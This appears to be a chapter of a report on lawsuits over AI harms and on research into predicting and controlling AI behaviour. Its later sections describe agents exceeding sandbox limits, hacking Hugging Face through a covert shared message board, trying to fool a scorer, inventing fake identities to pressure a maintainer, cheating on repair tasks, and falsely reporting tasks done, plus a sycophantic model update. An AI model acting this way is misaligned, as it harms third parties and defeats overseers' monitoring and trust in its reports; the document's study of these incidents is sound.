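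The claimants argued that Tesla could have limited where its software ran. They did not need to prove that it could have predicted this crash. McGee's carelessness reduced what Tesla owed but did not excuse the company, whereas after the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the driver. Juries don't publish their reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows which missing control persuaded them.

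### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a role-play app. That autumn his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. *Ensuring AI Safety*, a statement by Tech Justice Law, a group that represented her, calls the suit the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company. It also says that conduct that would be illegal for a person should not become immune because software carries it out.

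Character Technologies argued that free-speech law protects what its chatbots write and that the app is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether a better design would have saved her son.

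OpenAI faces similar claims in California. The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations went on. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had violated the terms of use by misusing it. If the parents are right about the flags, OpenAI could detect the danger but had not linked its monitoring to any way of stopping the conversation.

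Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the claimants want ChatGPT to end any conversation about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A judge might reasonably hesitate to order either measure, because ending the conversation could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and an automatic alert could expose a teenager to a relative he fears.

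Another family has a more specific argument about what OpenAI could have done. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to come off her medication in about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose. Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

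A rule in a document doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it, so the comparison proves less than the lawyers suggest. But it gives them a possible example of the reasonable alternative design that many American courts require. OpenAI replied that it has since discontinued the model. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after Wan died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that her case joins others over GPT-4o before a San Francisco court, where the families are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

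OpenAI defends itself differently when a user has hurt other people. A gunman killed two people and shot six others at Florida State University in April 2025, and prosecutors later reviewed the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Victims' families and survivors sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The claimants amended their suits, and by 25 November 2026 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

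British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI flagged an account belonging to the alleged shooter in 2025 but did not tell the police. If that is correct, the monitoring worked, and the court would have to decide what OpenAI owed to strangers once it had flagged the account. The unpredictability of language models would have little bearing on that question.

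### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Among other things, it also asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, describing it as safe or reliable, or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

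Much of Florida's evidence came from OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote that the defendants admit they provide a service "without fully knowing how it works", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His motion cites Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. It also cites Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who had written of "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control.

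OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and would resume only once it had additional safeguards. It also asked for industry-wide rules. The two sides therefore disagree partly over who decides when training may restart. A Florida judge may not have the power to decide that for models built elsewhere, because the statute Uthmeier relies on makes such orders effective "throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out.

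Ramakrishnan worried that liability would discourage developers from running tests. Using safety warnings as evidence could also discourage companies from giving them, since an executive who reads Florida's motion may conclude that it is safer to say nothing in public. Courts could reduce both risks by giving little weight to general warnings about the technology and much more to records showing that a company knew of a particular fault and did not fix it.

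Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for that condition, so the order might amount to a ban in practice.

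A spokesman for OpenAI answered that "no system is perfect", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The states can accept this without giving up their case, because a developer that can't prevent every harmful conversation may still have been able to prevent one that its software had repeatedly flagged. A year earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said that perfection was "impossible" but that Adam Raine's death was "avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

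### Suits over the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI, and Nvidia then announced that it was buying Hugging Face. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead on 29 September 2026. Its founder decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission.

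As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it. It says the attack on Hugging Face harmed it by forcing it to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time, which gives LASST's argument some support.

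A harder problem for LASST is proving that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a computer-crime statute that applies to someone who enters a system "knowingly and without permission", and on California's ban on blaming the AI. The ban doesn't prove that OpenAI had that knowledge. LASST might argue that the company knew enough about its agents' tendencies, or that whatever the agents "knew" counts as the company's knowledge. Accepting either argument would be a large step for a court. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

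Another group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits allege in their complaint, quoted in Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Matthias started from almost the same premise but concluded that makers could not justly be held responsible.

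Officials are also seeking information from AI developers without suing them. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Fifteen states have demanded information from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials can use such inquiries to obtain records that a private claimant might never see, but the inquiries don't by themselves settle who is liable.

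### California's complaint

Bonta filed California's own suit on 16 November 2026. It is the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. He had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room to add 100 more. It alleges violations of the unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares.

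Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported the more than 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, while others may have involved an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to reach. If OpenAI used a narrower definition for its public disclosures, that might explain part of the difference.

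Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and did not watch them properly, not that anyone should have guessed the agents would choose Hugging Face. That description is broad, but it passes the test of pointing to a precaution, because a developer can fix the environment and monitor the agents.

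Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also alleges OpenAI was well aware its models "do not behave predictably", and that during experiments it removed safeguards that it applies to the models it releases. OpenAI can reasonably answer the second allegation by saying that some tests have to run without filters, because a developer can't measure what a model is capable of while filters block the attempt.

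The allegations about monitoring are harder for OpenAI to rebut. According to WGCU's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. California also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that agents had got out of the test environment. If the state can prove this, the case begins to resemble that of the Therac-25, whose manufacturer had been warned and did too little in response.

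Much of the complaint is about honesty. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while it was breaking its own policies, and that it discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The state also says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted documents. These claims may be easier to prove than the ones about control, because a court can compare a company's statements with its records without deciding how well anyone could have contained the agents.

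In reply, OpenAI said California was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

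Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places where they should not have been. This supports OpenAI's complaint about fairness and is some evidence that current methods can't easily prevent such incidents. But it is a limited defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for going to sea without working radios, although hardly any tugs carried them. And the more common the problem was before July 2026, the harder it is for OpenAI to call the attack a surprise. OpenAI's best position is probably that the industry learned how serious the problem was from that summer's incidents, including OpenAI's own.

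California's case is also difficult because most of the public harm it describes has not happened. The state warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A judge who accepts that argument would come close to regulating, based on risks that are hard to estimate.

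### Penalties and orders

The state asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on the number of violations, which is undecided. The table shows what the two named defendants would owe together under different ways of counting violations.

| If each violation is ... | Number | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| an incident that OpenAI had disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
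| an incident that OpenAI reported to investigators | 80 | $400,000 |
| an agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| a person misled about safety (a hypothetical million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first three amounts are trivial for OpenAI. Investors put $366 billion into AI-related companies in California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. At $5,000 for each loss of control, the company would save money by paying the penalty instead of paying for the $1 million monitor from the earlier example. The amount in the last row is not trivial, and such counts are realistic in cases about deception. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted misleading communications individually and set a penalty of about $302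 million.

California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Neither remedy is ideal. OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face, so repaying improper gains would not cover the cost of cleaning up after the attack, and a company's profit from a test that goes wrong is hard to determine.

A binding order about testing could therefore matter more than the money, but someone would have to write its terms. Bonta said of ChatGPT's safety, "We leave it to them for the how" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). An order that specifies only the outcome, such as the one LASST wants, is easy to understand. But a developer that can't predict what its agents will do could be sure of obeying it only by cutting them off from the internet entirely, and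 OpenAI's agents have already got past one attempt to do that. An order that specifies the method would be easier to check, though it could soon be out of date.

### Which harms reach a judge

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI systems cause harm, since many injured people never sue. Moffatt was unusual in pursuing a few hundred dollars, which he could do because British Columbia has an inexpensive online tribunal. Even the best-known victim of an AI agent, Hugging Face, chose not to go to court.

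The number of suits can also overstate the harm. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and in a group that large some people will kill themselves whatever a chatbot tells them. A complaint that quotes a terrible conversation doesn't establish what would have happened without that conversation. Evidence exchanged before a trial is valuable for this reason, and the public loses out when a case settles. If the Garcia case had continued, the companies might have had to explain in open court what they knew about teenage users and which safeguards they had considered.

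George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that courts tend to decide close cases, because the two sides usually settle when they agree about who would win. OpenAI's victory over Walters and Tesla's defeat are therefore weak evidence about the claims that companies quietly paid to settle or that lawyers declined to bring.

A court case is a good way to put particular facts on record under oath and test a legal argument against them. Mobley's case has done this for the claim that a vendor only supplies a tool. No court has yet used a developer's own test records to examine the claim that the developer could not have controlled its language model.

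### Changes without a judgment

None of the judgments described here made a company change how it controls an AI model. Air Canada and Tesla had to pay money, and the orders against Workday and Character Technologies only allowed claims to continue.

Companies have changed their controls while suits were pending. OpenAI announced parental controls and other safety updates about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before it settled with Garcia. After the shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI agreed to new policies for working with the Canadian police.

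The lawsuits probably helped bring about OpenAI's parental controls, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity, the families' grief and the attention of officials, which all came at the same time. When OpenAI announced the controls, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to become a for-profit company. They could have delayed the plan or perhaps blocked it, which gave them leverage, and they met the company's lawyers that same week to press them about children's safety. When they let the plan go ahead in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that a safety committee would have the authority to halt the release of a model. That commitment is firmer than any promise about control that a court has yet obtained from a developer of language models.

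The closest thing to a court order about whether AI can be controlled is a 2023 settlement over facial recognition, an older kind of AI. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used the technology to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy or tracking false matches, and that staff followed and accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. After that, it would have to test and monitor any such system, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, with three years of the ban left, so those later conditions will never be tested.

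## Tests of how far developers can predict and correct behaviour

When the FTC set those conditions for Rite Aid, it assumed that a company can control its AI system. Researchers have since tested this assumption with language models and found some parts of control much harder than others.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy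 in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from post-training, in which a developer rewards the outputs it prefers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

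Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's maths, coding, chat and personality generally produced good results. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave more weight to the good results than to a few testers' unease and released the update.

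The user trial was a particularly poor check, because OpenAI was asking people whether they liked a model that it had just trained partly on what people liked. OpenAI also knew about this kind of fault but hadn't set up a way to measure it, so the episode is weak evidence that nobody can predict what a model will do. In its defence, a developer that held back every update because a tester felt uneasy would release very little, and OpenAI reversed this update within days. It now says it will block a release over problems of this kind, even when it can't measure them precisely.

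### Counting failures before release

OpenAI has since begun using a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave. The new model answers in place of the old one, and the company counts the bad replies. Because the conversations are real, the model gets fewer clues that it is being tested. In trials with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted trends in errors 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

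Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five of its recent models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded all the replies for 19 kinds of fault. The researchers compared the results with estimates from at least 200,000 real conversations per model. A fault with a true rate of 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, that fault will affect about 15,000 of them each week.

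Replaying only the last reply can't show how a different model would have changed the conversation up to that point, which matters for cases like Sewell Setzer's, where the conversations went on for months. The count also depends on the grader. One that wasn't instructed to check for flattery might have passed the April update too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper on the method, describes two remaining problems, simulating enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to find the misbehaviour.

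Some harmful answers are too rare to count this way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate their probability with a statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question once in 100,000 tries. The researchers make an altered copy that gives harmful answers much more often, say once in ten. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If every weight is 1/10,000, and 1,000 tries with the copy produce 100 harmful answers, the estimate for the original is

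100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000.

A tester can therefore estimate a one-in-100,000 risk with 1,000 tries, although real weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier. The method works on one question at a time, so testers still have to think of each question.

### Agents with few limits

For agents, what the surrounding software allows can matter as much as what the model tends to do. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and nearly free use of its own virtual computer, and could rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

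Researchers testing AI agents found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent declined to give a stranger a Social Security number from its owner's email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. Another agent promised a stranger that it would keep a secret. When she pressed it to delete the email containing the secret, it wiped its owner's local email set-up, but the email remained on the provider's server. A researcher told two other agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days.

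The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. One refused to forge the sender of an email however the researcher described the task, and another rejected more than 14 versions of an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules.

The paper describes eleven failures and five cases in which an attack or experiment did not go as its designers expected. These counts cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They wanted to show that particular failures can happen, which requires only one example of each.

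The study mostly tests limits that exist only in a model's training and instructions, since the software imposed few others. Such limits have a basic weakness, because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that it can't reliably tell which to obey. Some of the other failures look easier to fix. An owner can require a password for certain commands, or not give an agent the power to wipe an email account.

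Shapira and colleagues ask whether the stranger, the agent, the owner, the makers of the agent software or the developer of the model was at fault for the wiped account, but they leave the question open. The owner and the software's makers seem more at fault for the loss than the model's developer, because either could have restricted that command without knowing how the model would respond to pressure.

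### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents hacking challenges on simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the scope of the test. The experiment gives a rate for such behaviour, but only under unusual conditions.

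| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the 19 actions, but wrote that several had come close to causing it.

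The overall rate of 8 per cent of runs applies to the test conditions, not to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking. The public can't get these models in that configuration. The agents were also assigned a hacking task, whereas most customers want help with something else.

Mistakes in the set-up probably raised the rate further. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. These mistakes don't explain every case, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

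The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The table therefore contains less information than 122 independent trials would.

Filters would have hidden what the models could do, but AISI could have measured the models' hacking skills with much narrower internet access. AISI says it accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach.

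### Noticing and stopping

The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no system for watching the agents' actions as they happened and is now adding one.

An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for checking what it did. The agent that wiped its owner's email set-up wrongly reported that the secret was gone, and others in the same study said they had finished tasks when they hadn't. Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and AI systems can evade oversight.

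Stopping the systems was easier, and neither organisation had trouble doing it on computers it controlled. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old version of GPT-4o, partly because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The effects of an agent's actions can outlast the agent, though. AISI had to work with GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, and the agent started two background programs that were not set to stop. The agent's owner could have shut them down, but only after finding out they existed.

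### Evidence of losing control

People use "loss of control" for events as different as an agent contacting a stranger during a test and a system that nobody can ever switch off. The 2026 tests provide examples only of the first. AISI's agents did not try to break out of the isolated machines they ran on, and they stopped when staff ended the runs.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published five months before AISI's experiment, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the risks they cover have already caused documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The mildness of the incidents so far is therefore not very reassuring, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the agent may behave differently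 elsewhere.

AISI says its experiment was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction. This uncertainty would give some support to a developer who argued that its agent was only playing along with a game, although the maintainer in this experiment was a real person.

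### Repairing known faults

The most encouraging results come from tests of correcting behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

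Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the repair had covered:

(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

If a model avoids flattery in 60 per cent of cases before the repair and 70 per cent after, the repair has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another scores 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero.

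The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how someone measures success, and 82 per cent for deception. For sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update, they closed only 26 per cent. Even successful repairs usually made a fault less frequent but did not remove it.

The agents could have been training the models to pass particular tests, so the researchers hid one test for each fault from the agents. The leading methods improved scores on the hidden tests for all ten faults. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the repaired models did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

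The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic, where the research took place, thinks its monitoring caught most of the cheating but says this may not be true of future models.

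In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for a method that used about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was trying to improve scores on the same audit that the researchers used to judge the result, so the improvement may be smaller on other measures. No one checked whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

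None of this shows that developers can repair faults they don't know about, because the hidden tests were new tests for known faults. Chen and colleagues say their agents have nothing to improve without a test for the fault. In April 2025, such agents could have helped OpenAI with sycophancy only after somebody had decided to measure it.

The study suggests that developers could reduce a fault soon after discovering it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. If the results hold for commercial models, a developer that has known about a fault for six months will find it harder to argue that it could do nothing. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a proper test, which would shorten the delay further.

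### Predicting an act and knowing a rate

Nobody at AISI predicted that an agent would invent people to vouch for its code. AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Once it had counted the runs, however, it knew something useful about the next ones. If an agent goes out of bounds in a proportion r of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it will happen at least once in n runs is

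1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

For Mythos 5, r was 9/43, so ten more runs under the same conditions would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. With only 43 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent, and the runs weren't fully independent. But even at 11 per cent, the chance would be roughly two in three. Someone who repeated the experiment unchanged would have good reason to expect an unsanctioned action, even though they could not say which run would go wrong or which stranger the agent would contact.

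A company rarely needs to identify the individual error to choose a precaution, although Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge because it doesn't identify that error. AISI's new network controls should work whichever project an agent would have picked, and a confirmation step protects every hotel booking. The error rate is often enough to decide whether such a precaution is worth its cost, because it is the p(x) in the economists' accident model. The best evidence for a court would be two rates, one with the precaution and one without. AISI's figures cover only runs with the filters off, so they don't show how much the filters would have helped.

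A developer can fairly object when someone applies a failure rate from one setting to another. Mythos 5's 21 per cent rate is of little use for predicting how the model will behave when an office worker asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. The same objection applies to reassuring results. A test that finds no failures also never proves that the rate is zero. The table shows the highest rate that remains plausible after such a test. At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

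| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a million similar uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% | 66,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The five other models in AISI's experiment could therefore still have a fairly high failure rate despite their 44 clean runs, even if all five behave alike. A developer that has run 100,000 realistic trials has a much stronger case that it took care, but if its system is used a million times a week, it should still plan for some failures.

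These calculations are possible only if someone has decided what to count. In April 2025, OpenAI could have known how often GPT-4o was sycophantic, but it didn't because it had no release test for sycophancy. An injured user could argue that a reasonable developer would have measured a fault already named in its own rules. That argument would not work for the voice assistant that restarts a hospital pump, because no developer would have had a reason to count restarted pumps before the first failure.

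## What investigations of real incidents found

By the end of May 2026, OpenAI had seen a kind of failure that would later matter, so it had reason to start counting such cases. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message channel that nobody had meant the agents to have, and had also found agents on the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. About eight weeks later, the company discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

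Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August, one a technical report by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and says it never meant to release. The rest ran without the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers can use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands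 of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they all shared a server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave one another messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents using this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

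Within hours, the agents had worked out the flags without doing the exercises. But some had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their logs and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet, and others reasoned that Hugging Face's files might contain clues about how the scorer worked.

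About 700 agents joined the attack. It began early on Saturday 11 July and ended on Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. The agents had run commands on 41 of its servers, taken credentials for its internal systems, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

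The agents did not need to do any of this to pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have handed in the flags they already had.

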